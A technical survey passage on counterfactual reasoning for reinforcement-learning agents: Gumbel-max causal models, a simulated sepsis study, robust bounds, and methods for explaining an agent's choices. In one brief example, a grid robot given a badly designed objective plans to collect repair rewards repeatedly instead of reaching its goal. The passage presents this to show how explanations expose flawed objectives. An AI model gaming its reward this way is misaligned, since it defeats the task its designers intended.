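A more serious fault is to attribute to the agent's action an effect that the environment caused. Suppose a headwind stops a driving rover and would have stopped a creeping one too. If the model fails to infer the wind, it attributes the failure to driving and predicts that creeping would have worked. Buesing and colleagues warn that such errors make predictions too optimistic for actions the agent didn't take. The symptom is an alternative that keeps outperforming the original action in replays but brings no improvement when the agent tries it.

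Checking the inferred noise can reveal this fault before anyone tries the alternative. If the logged agent couldn't see the noise, then over many episodes in similar situations, the inferred noise should have the same distribution after driving as after creeping. If the model infers bad ground mainly after one of these actions, either its inference is wrong or the agent knew something that the log omits, as the porter did. *WhatIf* proposes training the model to avoid this dependence of the inferred noise on the action. The model predicts the result of another action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome.

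The opposite error is to credit an action for good luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines agents that learn which action to take to reach a desired total reward. When chance affects the results, these agents may copy a poor action that happened to be followed by a good outcome, no matter how much data they have.

Replays can also give the policy information the agent would not have had. In the door example, an open door is worth 1 and using the key subtracts 0.3. If we choose the best action separately for each replayed door, we push the unlocked ones and use the key on the locked ones, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. An agent that can't see the lock and has one attempt can average at most 0.80. A replayed policy should therefore choose its actions using only what the agent could have observed at the time. A replayed value higher than any the agent achieves in practice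 suggests that the policy used the inferred noise to choose its actions.

Some faults are visible in the rollout itself. When two rollouts share their noise, anything the action can't affect should be identical in both. When Hafner and colleagues tested Minecraft models, a player placed a few blocks inside a competing model called Oasis, and the model soon added large structures the player hadn't built.

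## Checking how far a counterfactual depends on the chosen model

The two equations for the rover stuck on sand had the same transition table but gave different probabilities, 2/3 and 1, that creeping would have worked. With more than two possible outcomes, models that share a transition table can contradict each other completely.

### One table, contradictory answers

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states.

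| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent took the first action and outcome 2 followed. What would the alternative have led to?

As before, we can turn the table into a structural causal model by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments and drawing a uniform number U. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the observed outcome 2 covers 0.25 to 0.5 under the action taken, so U must lie in that range. Outcome 3 covers the same range under the alternative action, so the alternative would certainly have led to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, U still lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but outcome 4 covers 0.25 to 0.75 under the alternative, so the counterfactual outcome is certainly 4. If outcome 2 comes first, it covers 0 to 0.25 under both actions, so the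 counterfactual outcome is certainly 2.

All three models reproduce the table exactly, so no experiment can distinguish them. A model can also use one of the three orderings at random, which gives any probabilities in between. Outcomes 2, 3 and 4 can therefore each have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1. We can conclude from the table only that outcome 1 would not have happened.

Continuous outcomes have the same problem. *WhatIf* compares two models with standard normal noise U. In one model, the outcome is U under both actions. In the other, it is U under the first action and −U under the second. Switching from the first action to the second has an average effect of zero in both models, but the individual effect is 0 in one and −2U in the other, where switching lowers the outcome half the time.

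### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag wanted to exclude answers like outcome 3. Switching to the alternative leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged and lowers that of outcome 3, so it would be odd if the switch turned a 2 into a 3. Their condition, *counterfactual stability*, compares each outcome's probability p under the action taken with its probability p′ under the alternative. If outcome i happened, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

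p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

The ratios for outcomes 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so outcome 2 could have become outcome 4, but not outcomes 1 or 3.

With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an older assumption from epidemiology that the action with the higher success rate works in every case where the other does. For the rover, creeping therefore works whenever driving does, which selects the equation that gives 2/3.

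With four outcomes, stability doesn't determine the probabilities, so Oberst and Sontag propose a specific model that satisfies it. The *Gumbel-max* model has a separate noise term for each outcome and works as follows:

1. For each outcome j, draw uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ). Numbers produced this way follow a Gumbel distribution.
2. Give each outcome the score log pⱼ + gⱼ.
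3. The outcome with the highest score happens.

Each outcome then occurs with exactly the probability in the table. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep the noise and replace p with p′.

Suppose g₂ is 1.5, g₄ is 1.0, and outcomes 1 and 3 have lower scores. Under the action taken, outcome 2 scores log 0.25 + 1.5 = 0.11 and outcome 4 scores log 0.2 + 1.0 = −0.61, so outcome 2 happens. Under the alternative, outcome 2 keeps its score but outcome 4 rises to 0.31, so outcome 4 happens instead. If g₄ were 0.5, outcome 4 would rise only to −0.19, and outcome 2 would happen again. Outcome 3 cannot overtake outcome 2, because outcome 3's score falls under the alternative.

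Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive the probability that both actions lead to the same outcome i in this model:

1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ)).

For outcome 2, this is 1 / (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) = 0.19. Dividing by 0.25, the original probability of outcome 2, gives 0.77. The remaining 0.23 is the probability of outcome 4.

The figure of 0.77 depends on the Gumbel noise as well as on stability. Two of the three orderings above also satisfy stability for this table, but one gives the answer 2 with certainty and the other gives 4 with certainty. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that satisfies stability for every possible table, but many models may satisfy it for a particular table.

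### The sepsis study

To replay a whole episode under a new policy, Oberst and Sontag apply the mechanism at every time step:

1. For each recorded transition, sample noise that makes the recorded next state win. The simplest way is to keep drawing and discard every draw that gives a different state. A faster way is to draw the winning score first and then draw the other scores from below it.
2. Start from the recorded first state and let the new policy choose an action.
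3. Look up the probabilities for that state and action, add that time step's noise, and move to the state with the highest score. Repeat to the end of the episode.

Since the procedure needs only transition probabilities between discrete states, we can apply it to a model that somebody else has already fitted.

Oberst and Sontag used such replays to look for errors in a learned treatment policy. They simulated the heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At every step the policy could give any combination of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. Patients died if three of the four vital signs were abnormal at once, and went home when all four were normal and all treatment had stopped. The reward was 1 for going home and −1 for dying. One patient in five had diabetes, which made glucose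 fluctuate more.

The simulated physician followed the best policy for the full model, including glucose and diabetes, except that it took a random alternative action 5% of the time. The experimenters recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and estimated a transition table by counting. They then computed the best policy for that table. They expected this policy to be worse than the physician's because the records lacked those two variables.

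Two ordinary evaluation methods, reweighting the recorded rewards and running fresh rollouts in the learned model, both rated the new policy above the physician. But when the experimenters ran the policy in the simulator, it did worse than the physician. The average over replays overestimated the policy's performance about as much as the average over rollouts did, because both used the learned model's faulty table.

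Unlike a fresh rollout, a replay belongs to a particular patient. Oberst and Sontag drew five replays per patient and compared the most common ending with the recorded one. For 10% of the recorded patients, the record ended in death but the most common ending in the replays was discharge. A doctor can check such a claim against the patient's chart. In the case they present, all five replays ended in discharge after the new policy stopped treatment, but the full record showed that the patient's glucose was dangerously low. In the data, patients with three normal vital signs usually went home once treatment stopped, so the learned model predicted that this patient would too. Glucose was a confounder because the physician could see it and the model could not.

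The replays were wrong about this patient, but they were specific enough for somebody to trace the error to the transition table. Because the flaw was there, replays with a different noise model would probably have led to the same discovery. The experimenters had planted the flaw and knew which variable to look at, so the study doesn't show how often doctors would find a flaw they didn't already know about.

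### Learning the mechanism

Lorberbom and colleagues choose the model by how well it meets a measurable goal, such as low variance in the difference between two actions' outcomes. The way a model pairs these outcomes changes the variance of their difference but not its average, as with shared noise in rollouts.

Their main model generalises Gumbel-max by first drawing a hidden cluster at random, then applying the Gumbel-max rule to probabilities that a neural network has adjusted for that cluster. The network's design guarantees that the adjusted probabilities average to the original table. The network is trained to minimise the variance for a chosen set of comparisons.

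In one test with random probabilities and a reward equal to the outcome's number, the difference in reward between two actions had a variance of 14.0 under Gumbel-max and 8.8 under the learned model. Ordered segments with a shared U gave 8.1, the lowest possible. When the reward rose and fell irregularly across outcomes, ordered segments gave 0.91, which was worse than drawing the two outcomes separately (0.83). Gumbel-max gave 0.50, the learned model 0.21, and the best possible pairing 0.11. The learned model also had a lower variance than the fixed ones on single steps of the sepsis simulator, but Lorberbom and colleagues did not test whole episodes.

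Lower variance reduces the number of samples needed to estimate an average, but it isn't evidence of what would have happened to a particular patient. Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can confirm or reject the choice of model. A natural alternative goal is to keep the outcome the same as often as possible. Gumbel-max doesn't achieve this. In the example, it changes outcome 2 in 23% of cases, while the ordering with outcome 2 first never changes it. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single model can achieve this goal for every pair of distributions over three outcomes.

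### Bounds over every compatible model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) computes the range of answers across all compatible models. It treats each possible value of the noise as a complete list of what would happen in every state under every action. A model assigns each list a probability, and for any state and action, the probabilities of the lists that lead to a given next state must add up to the corresponding entry in the transition table. Finding the smallest and largest counterfactual probability is then a linear optimisation problem, but it is too large to solve directly because the rover's 200 states and 4 actions allow 200⁸⁰⁰ lists.

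Lally and colleagues prove that the solution has a simple formula. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and q the probability of the outcome we are asking about under the alternative. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p).

The observed outcome happens in a share p of all cases, and the alternative leads to the other outcome in a share q. The overlap between these two groups of cases is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. Dividing the overlap by p gives its share of the cases that match the observation. For the stuck rover, p is 0.3 and q is 0.9, so the overlap is between 0.2 and 0.3 and the answer is between 2/3 and 1, which are the values the two equations for creeping gave.

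The range of counterfactual probabilities is narrow if the observed outcome was nearly certain, but it is often wide after a rare failure, which is when people most want to know what would have happened. The range also widens as the number of steps grows. If each of ten steps would have gone well with a probability between 0.9 and 1, the probability that all ten would have gone well is between 0.35 and 1.

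To narrow the ranges, Lally and colleagues assume stability and add a condition of their own, *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under this condition, observing an outcome can't lower its probability under the alternative below its value in the table, and not observing a possible outcome can't raise its probability above that value. In their motivating example, which has three states, the agent moves to state 1, but it could also have moved to state 0 or state 2, and those two were equally likely. Had it started somewhere else, the table gives state 0 a probability of 0.4 and state 2 a probability of 0.6. The observation favours neither state 0 nor state 2, but Gumbel-max changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Under counterfactual monotonicity they stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

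Applying all of these methods to the four-outcome example gives the following probabilities:

| Model or assumption | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Any compatible model | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

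Both assumptions can be false. If the correct equation for the stuck rover is the one that gives a probability of 1, counterfactual monotonicity still caps the probability at 0.9, so the narrower range excludes the true value. Lally and colleagues therefore also give formulas that don't use these assumptions, for cases where an expert rejects them.

### Policies for the worst case

Lally and colleagues compute these ranges for every transition at every step of a recorded episode, and call the result an *interval counterfactual MDP*. A planner then works backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the best value under the least favourable probabilities P in the range:

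Vₜ(s) = max_a min_P [R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′)].

If the transition table and the assumptions are correct, the policy's expected reward can't fall below this value, whichever compatible model is true.

The tests used five environments. Two were small grids with a goal and a hazard, where a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 in one grid and 0.4 in the other. The other three were a version of the sepsis simulator with larger rewards, a frozen lake with holes, and a task in which one aircraft avoids another. The last two columns of the table give the average worst-case value over 100 recorded episodes for the robust policy and for a policy planned with the Gumbel-max model.

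| Environment | Average range, no assumptions | Average range, both assumptions | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy necessarily does better in this comparison because it is designed to maximise the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much a planner can lose by relying on one model. On a sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, and neither policy reliably improved on the record. On less disastrous episodes, the robust policy often kept to the recorded actions, where the ranges are narrowest.

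The assumptions seem to narrow the ranges only slightly, which Lally and colleagues take as a sign that the assumptions are not too restrictive. But the averages omit every transition with an upper bound of 0. In the four-outcome example, stability narrows the range for outcome 3 from "0 to 1" to 0, and such an average would omit that change.

The formulas are also fast. Building the ranges took between 4 and 251 times less time than estimating the Gumbel-max probabilities by sampling.

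### Adding uncertainty from limited data

These ranges assume that the transition table is exact. A follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026), allows for a table estimated from data. It replaces each probability with a confidence interval and finds the lowest and highest answers across all tables within the intervals and all causal models that fit each table. If the intervals contain the true table with 90% confidence, the resulting ranges contain the true answers with at least 90% confidence.

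Suppose the data show only that driving on sand fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.35, and that creeping works with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. The probability that creeping would have worked for the stuck rover then has a lower bound of (0.25 + 0.85 − 1)/0.25 = 0.4, so its range widens from [2/3, 1] to [0.4, 1].

More data can remove only part of the uncertainty. In the grid with reliable moves, the experimenters bounded a policy's value for each of 100 recorded episodes and averaged the bounds. The policy's true value was 333.

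| Table estimated from | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated episodes | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 simulated episodes | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 simulated episodes | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact table | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The last 138 points come from not knowing the causal model. They remain even though all compatible models agree on the policy's average value, because the method takes the best and worst case for each episode separately.

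Given a recorded episode and a target reward, the follow-up also finds the fewest actions that a policy would have to change for its expected reward to reach the target even in the worst case. It uses the same planner as before, with a counter for the remaining changes. In one episode, the agent had walked into a fire. With one change allowed, the policy turned back towards the start at the second step, and most replays avoided the fire but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached the goal. Planning with Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed, especially in the aircraft task and the grid with reliable moves.

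The robust number can be too large, because the worst case may combine probabilities from causal models that could not all be true at once. The method requires a finite set of fully observed states, knowledge of which transitions are possible, and no hidden confounders.

### What to report

A single number, with its sampling error, is appropriate for an average over a fair sample of cases, such as the expected reward of a new policy, because every model compatible with a correct table gives the same average. In tests by Lally and colleagues, Gumbel-max replays came close to a policy's true value, and the average bounds contained it. A single number is also appropriate when the record and the rules fully determine the counterfactual outcome. For example, a failed push may show that the door was locked and that the key would have opened it.

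A claim about a single episode should be a range if chance affected the result. The table alone justifies saying that creeping would have worked with a probability between 2/3 and 1, but saying exactly 2/3 also requires the assumption that creeping works wherever driving does. If we report a narrower range, we should state the assumptions behind it and give the wider one too. Gumbel-max probabilities are useful for choosing which records an expert should review, but not as the probability that a particular patient would have lived.

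A counterfactual claim should not be reported if the range runs from 0 to 1, if a confounder has distorted the table, or if nobody has tried the alternative in that state and no other evidence shows what it does. A distorted table is more dangerous than the other two cases because the formulas can still produce a narrow range. In the sepsis study, even narrow bounds computed from the learned table would not have accounted for glucose.

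## Explaining an agent's action from a causal model

A person watching an agent often wants to know why it took one action instead of another. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, call the chosen action the fact and the alternative the foil, and divide explanation into four steps: identifying which fact and foil the person has in mind, finding the causes of the choice, selecting a few to mention, and presenting them in words or pictures. Researchers disagree mainly about the second step, because they differ on what counts as a cause of an action.

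### Putting actions on the arrows

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *action influence model*, which much of the later work extends or criticises. It is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. An arrow from X to Y labelled *a* means that X influences Y when the agent does *a*, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that changes it.

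The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent has four actions, and the causal graph has nine state variables. Building a supply depot changes the number of depots, which also depends on the number of workers. Training soldiers changes the number of units, which also depends on the depots and the barracks. Attacking with those units destroys enemy units and buildings, which brings the reward.

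The method has three stages:

1. *Draw the graph.* An expert supplies the arrows and their actions.
2. *Fit the equations.* While the agent trains, the program stores its transitions and fits a regression for each equation. A step on which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for depots.
3. *Follow the arrows.* To explain an action, the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches variables with no outgoing arrows, which stand for the rewards. For building a depot, the causal chain is depots → units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

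Long chains would overwhelm the listener, so the program shortens them. It keeps the first variable, which is the immediate reason for the action, and the last two, which describe the goal. In a chain of five variables, it drops the second and third. The StarCraft chain is short enough that the program keeps every variable.

Answering a "why not?" question requires two causal chains, one for the action the agent took and one for the alternative. In the worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds another depot, and somebody asks why it didn't build barracks. The program takes the chain for depots with the current values, and the chain for barracks with the values that would have made barracks the right choice according to the model. Only the number of depots differs, so the explanation gives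 that difference, 1 depot now against 3 desired, along with the goal.

The sentence the program produces is vaguer than this. It says that building a depot is preferable because it leads to more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, although "I have one depot and want three before I build barracks" would be more informative.

The 3 describes the situation in which the agent should build barracks. It isn't a prediction, since building barracks wouldn't have produced two more depots. The answer therefore leaves out what building barracks would have led to in this game. The method also never infers noise, because it sets every state variable to its current value. This makes its counterfactuals weaker than the three-step kind.

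### A good action and the agent's reasons

The equations describe the environment, so they show why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. For example, an agent might build a depot every two minutes regardless of the game's state. Its depots still make more units possible, so the graph gives the same causal chain as it would for an agent that counts its depots. The same group raises this objection in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

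The group therefore adds a model of the policy, a decision tree trained to imitate the agent's recorded choices. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state variables, and it has only as many end points as there are actions, which keeps the explanations short. To explain an action, the program takes the variables tested on the tree's path to that action, removes those that aren't on the action's causal chain, and adds the goal.

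In one example, an agent with 4 units and 1 barracks builds a depot. The tree tests both numbers, but barracks aren't on the chain that leads from depots to the reward. The explanation therefore mentions only the 4 units and the goal.

To answer a "why not?" question, the program moves the tested values slightly past their thresholds, starting with the last test, until the tree picks the action the user asked about. When an agent with three barracks builds a depot, for example, the program lowers the barracks count to 1.99 and the tree switches to building barracks. The contrast is now about the agent's behaviour: it has three barracks and would have built another if it had two or fewer.

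Removing variables that are off the chain partly undoes the answer to the objection. In the lever task of Caron and colleagues, some agents relied on a light that had no effect on the reward. A decision tree would probably have included the light, but the program would have deleted it because it isn't on the path from the lever to the reward. Someone looking for mistakes in a policy should therefore read the tree before these variables are removed. Because the tree only imitates the agent, it also explains the wrong policy wherever their choices differ.

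The paper's other addition is the *distal action*, a later action that the present one makes possible. When the group asked people to explain an agent's behaviour, people often mentioned what the agent would do next. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes somebody to slip the next day.

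A recurrent neural network finds the distal action by predicting the next action in the chain from recent states and actions. The explanation includes this action only if it lies on the causal chain of the current one. For an agent that trains soldiers, the explanation then includes that this enables an attack. However, the network learns which actions tend to follow which, and this isn't evidence that the first enables the second. In StarCraft the rules support the word "enable", since an agent without barracks can't train soldiers. In other environments, the predicted action might just be one the agent habitually takes next.

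### Discovering the graph and following it through time

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, find the graph with conditional independence tests, much as Wang and colleagues do, so an expert doesn't have to draw it. They treat actions as ordinary variables, which gives one graph for all actions, whereas an action influence model must specify which arrows matter under each action. Learning a separate graph per action would split the data into small portions and would be impossible for an action such as a throttle setting, which has infinitely many values.

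Yu and colleagues get the missing information from attention weights. The network that predicts a variable gives each of the variable's parents a weight and combines their contributions in proportion. The weight of parent i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q)),

where the network computes the vector q from the action and learns one vector k for each state variable. The sum runs over the parents among the state variables, and the action itself gets the remaining weight. If two parents have products k · q of 2 and −1, their weights are 0.84 and 0.04, and the action's is 0.11. With a threshold of 0.1, the first parent keeps its arrow under this action and the second loses it.

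The weights depend on the action but not on the state, so for a given action, an arrow is either present in every state or absent from every state. The model can't represent two robot arms that affect each other only when they are close together. That would require a local causal graph.

To build a causal chain over several steps, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates the most likely future with the model and the agent's policy, or uses the recorded future if there is one.
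2. It copies the graph once for each step and keeps the arrows that are active under that step's action.
3. At the first step, it also removes the arrows into any variable that the action can't affect.
4. It keeps the paths that lead from the current state to the rewards the listener has asked about.

One test used a StarCraft task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for every marine it trains. The agent builds supply depots, which raises their number from 7 to 11 and reduces its money from 505 to 330. Over the next steps, the number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 and then to 6, and after four steps the agent has 6 marines, up from 0. The shortened explanation is that the agent builds depots because this eventually raises the number of marines from 0 to 6.

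That explanation overstates the depots' effect, since later actions built the barracks and trained the marines. Yu and colleagues add that depots allow the agent to build barracks, but the game requires only one depot for this, and the agent already had seven. An arrow in the graph means only that depots can affect barracks, so it doesn't show that four more depots did so here.

We can explain why an agent chose one action over another by simulating a future in which it takes the other action first. Yu and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as the variables that differ between the shortened causal chains for the two actions. But they compare what actually happened after the chosen action with a simulation of the alternative, so any good luck in the record makes the chosen action look better. Simulating the alternative with the noise inferred from the record would avoid this.

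Missing arrows also distort the explanations. More workers collect more minerals, but the discovered graph has no arrow from workers to money because the agent hardly experimented with building workers. In a spacecraft-landing task, the tests found no causes for whether the craft came to rest. The paper concludes that coming to rest is not important to the policy. However, it also attributes the missing arrows to a lack of suitable data, and an outcome could matter to the policy even if the data don't reveal its causes.

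To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built an environment with five state variables, four actions and many misleading correlations. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether one variable depends on another under a given action.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Discovered graph, then attention | 99.3% |
| Separate graph for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention without a discovered graph | 90.0% |

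The environment's equations contain 26 of the 100 possible dependencies. If the score counts all 100, a method that reported no dependencies would get 74%. Attention alone also did badly in the marine task, where it gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. The two rise together because the agent builds more depots as the game goes on.

The model is accurate enough both to explain a policy and to train one. In four tasks, agents that learned from its rollouts did almost as well as agents with dense models. They learned faster than agents with no model in two tasks and reached a higher reward in the marine task. In the fourth task, landing with continuous throttles, their final rewards were similar to those of agents with no model, but they learned more steadily.

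Yu and colleagues answer the objection about the agent's reasons by pointing to this dual use. If a policy was trained on the model's rollouts, the agent learned an action's value from the same model that is used to explain the action. That brings the explanation closer to the policy, but the policy is still a separate network and could have learned to follow the clock. The answer doesn't apply to a policy trained another way, such as the one for the continuous-throttle lander, whose actions the paper explains using a model fitted afterwards to 150,000 recorded steps.

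Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (*CausalXRL*, 2026) argue that labelling arrows with actions reveals little in games with many units. For example, attacking units always damage the enemy's base by design, and a viewer can see it happen. Their graphs instead connect summary variables chosen by experts, such as the number of units of each type, and show how one number affects changes in another. This suits questions about strategy better than questions about a single move. Zhang and colleagues also argue that independence tests take too long, but the worst-case bound they cite doesn't apply to Yu and colleagues' method, which needs only one test per pair of variables.

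### Modelling the decision instead of the environment

Nashed and colleagues meet the objection most directly, by making the calculation that chooses the action into the structural causal model. They use two graphs. In the first, the state variables determine the state, and a fixed policy turns the state into an action. This graph shows how the agent would have acted in a different state. In the second, rewards and transition probabilities determine the value of each state, and the values determine the action. Its main equation is the one a planner solves for the best values:

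V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The second graph shows how the agent would have acted if it had believed something else about the world or wanted something else.

A variable counts as a cause if changing it would change the action. Sometimes changing it has this effect only if we change other variables too. It then counts as a cause only if those other changes alone would leave the action as it was. The variable's *responsibility* is 1/(1 + the number of other variables we had to change).

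Suppose a rover creeps whenever the ground is sandy or it is night, and otherwise drives. On sand by day, changing the ground to firm makes the rover drive, so the ground has responsibility 1. On sand at night, the rover would still creep if only the ground changed. If we first change night to day, the rover still creeps, and changing the ground then makes it drive. The ground is again a cause, but with responsibility 1/2. The paper's algorithm, MeanRESP, averages such scores over the possible changes.

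The main illustration is a robot on a grid with four goals, some service stations and a limited time before it breaks down. At a junction, it turns left. The same action has different causes depending on which part of the decision we ask about:

| Question | Causes, with responsibility |
|---|---|
| Which rewards mattered? | Goal 3 (0.55), goal 1 (0.30) |
| Which transition probabilities mattered? | Those for turning right (0.66), those for turning left (0.56) |
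| Which future mattered most? | Reaching goal 1 |

Turning right would almost certainly have led to goal 3, which carries a penalty of 40. A high enough reward there would have changed the robot's choice. In the last row, goal 1 matters more than goal 2 because it contributes more to the expected reward, even though turning left is more likely to lead to goal 2.

Explanations like these can expose a badly designed objective. In another version, each repair gave the robot a reward of 2 instead of a penalty of 1. The robot still turned left, but the reward at goal 1 was no longer a cause of that turn. The robot planned to visit a service station and collect the repair reward repeatedly, so it would never reach goal 1.

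Checking every combination of changes takes exponential time, so MeanRESP can also sample them. Any variable that sampling identifies is a cause under the definition, but sampling can miss some causes. After n samples, the probability of missing a cause with responsibility ρ is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 50 samples, this bound is 0.5% for a responsibility of 0.1 and 61% for a responsibility of 0.01.

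The first graph has no arrows between state variables, so the method considers states that can't occur. When the robot is at an ordinary square, the method lists "this is an ordinary square" as a cause, since the robot would stop for repairs if the square were a service station. The listener may find this odd, because no service station could be there. If the policy is a neural network, only the first graph is useful, because the network contains no explicit rewards or transition probabilities to change.

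An explanation of the decision also reflects any errors in the agent's model. If the robot turned left because a probability in its transition table is wrong, MeanRESP correctly identifies that probability as the cause, but doesn't show whether turning left was a good idea.

### Ranking causes by simulating alternatives

The graphs so far have a fixed list of variables, which is awkward in traffic, where cars come and go. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, do without a graph. Their method, CEMA, needs only a model that can simulate how the situation might develop, including how the agent itself would act. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes after another car has cut in front of it and slowed down. CEMA explains this in three steps:

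1. *Roll back* the recording to a moment before the lane change.
2. *Simulate* many continuations from there, 100 in the experiments. In some of them the car changes lanes and in others it doesn't.
3. *Compare* the continuations to see what goes along with changing lanes.

The comparison produces two kinds of answer, the first of which concerns the agent's goals. CEMA averages each part of the reward, such as travel time or comfort, over the continuations with the lane change and subtracts the average over those without it. Here the largest difference is in travel time, so the answer to "why did you change lanes?" is that the lane change shortens the trip.

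The second kind concerns the other drivers. CEMA describes their behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as "is slowing down", and trains a simple classifier to predict from these whether the car will change lanes. It proposes the features with the largest weights as the causes. If a user then asks why changing lanes is faster, CEMA answers that the other car is slower and decelerating. It can also answer "why aren't you going straight?" by comparing the continuations in which the car goes straight with those in which it changes lanes.

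CEMA identified the main causes in four traffic scenes, in line with experts' explanations. It still did so when the experimenters expanded the first scene to 20 vehicles and 180 features. The results changed little when they ran fewer simulations or made the predictions of other drivers less accurate.

The method is vulnerable to confounding because lane changes are not assigned at random. Suppose the car ahead slows down in half of the continuations. If it does, the trip takes 20 seconds with a lane change and 30 without. If it doesn't, the times are 16 and 15. A driver who changes lanes only when the car ahead slows down will average 20 seconds with a lane change and 15 without. Changing lanes then appears to add 5 seconds, although it saved 10 each time. When they compare rewards, Gyevnar and colleagues reduce this risk by rolling back only to just before the action, so that every continuation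 has the same observed traffic up to that point.

A feature can also correlate with an action because the action affects the feature, its supposed cause. For example, one feature is whether the other car is slower than the agent's car, measured from the start of the lane change onwards. Changing lanes lets the agent's car go faster, which makes the other car relatively slower. A feature measured before the lane change doesn't have this problem, and CEMA reports such earlier causes separately.

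CEMA addresses the objection about the agent's reasons by including the agent's own planner in its simulations. A feature gets a large weight because the planner's choices vary with it, whether or not those choices are good. If a generic model of a sensible driver replaced the planner, the explanations would describe that driver instead of the agent.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also experiment on the agent, but to explain its whole policy. They add random disturbances to its actions, record the effect on the total reward, and fit a small causal model that approximately reproduces this effect. In tasks such as robot table tennis, the method revealed biases and typical failures of trained policies. Because the disturbances are random, the confounding in the traffic example can't arise.

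### Explaining choices made from a belief

An agent that can't observe the state acts on its belief, so an explanation of its action has to refer to that belief as well. For example, "because the ground was icy" is the wrong explanation for a rover's action if the rover had no information about the ice.

For a POMDP policy, the α-vectors from planning provide the contrast. The advantage of action a over action a′ is

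Σₛ b(s) [αₐ(s) − αₐ′(s)],

which has one term for each hidden state. For the rover that chooses between driving and a detour, driving is better by 0.3 on normal ground and worse by 0.1 on ice. When it considers the two kinds of ground equally likely, normal ground contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in favour of driving and ice contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 against, so it drives. After one failed move, the contributions are 0.05 in favour and 0.08 against, so it takes the detour.

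A complete explanation of the rover's detour connects the observation to the belief and the belief to the choice. The last move failed, which lowered the probability of normal ground to 0.17, and the rover drives only if this probability is above 0.25. Nashed and colleagues mention earlier work that explained POMDP policies by reporting probabilities, and warn that people are bad at using them. It may be more useful to tell a passenger that the last move failed, so the ground is probably icy.

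Some choices also depend on what the agent expects to learn. With the same belief, the rover may take the detour if it has one decision left but drive if it has two. An explanation that mentioned only the ground would make the choices look inconsistent. For the second choice, the explanation should add that driving is a test and describe what the rover will do after each result. This case resembles one with a distal action, except that the present action provides information instead of making the later one physically possible.

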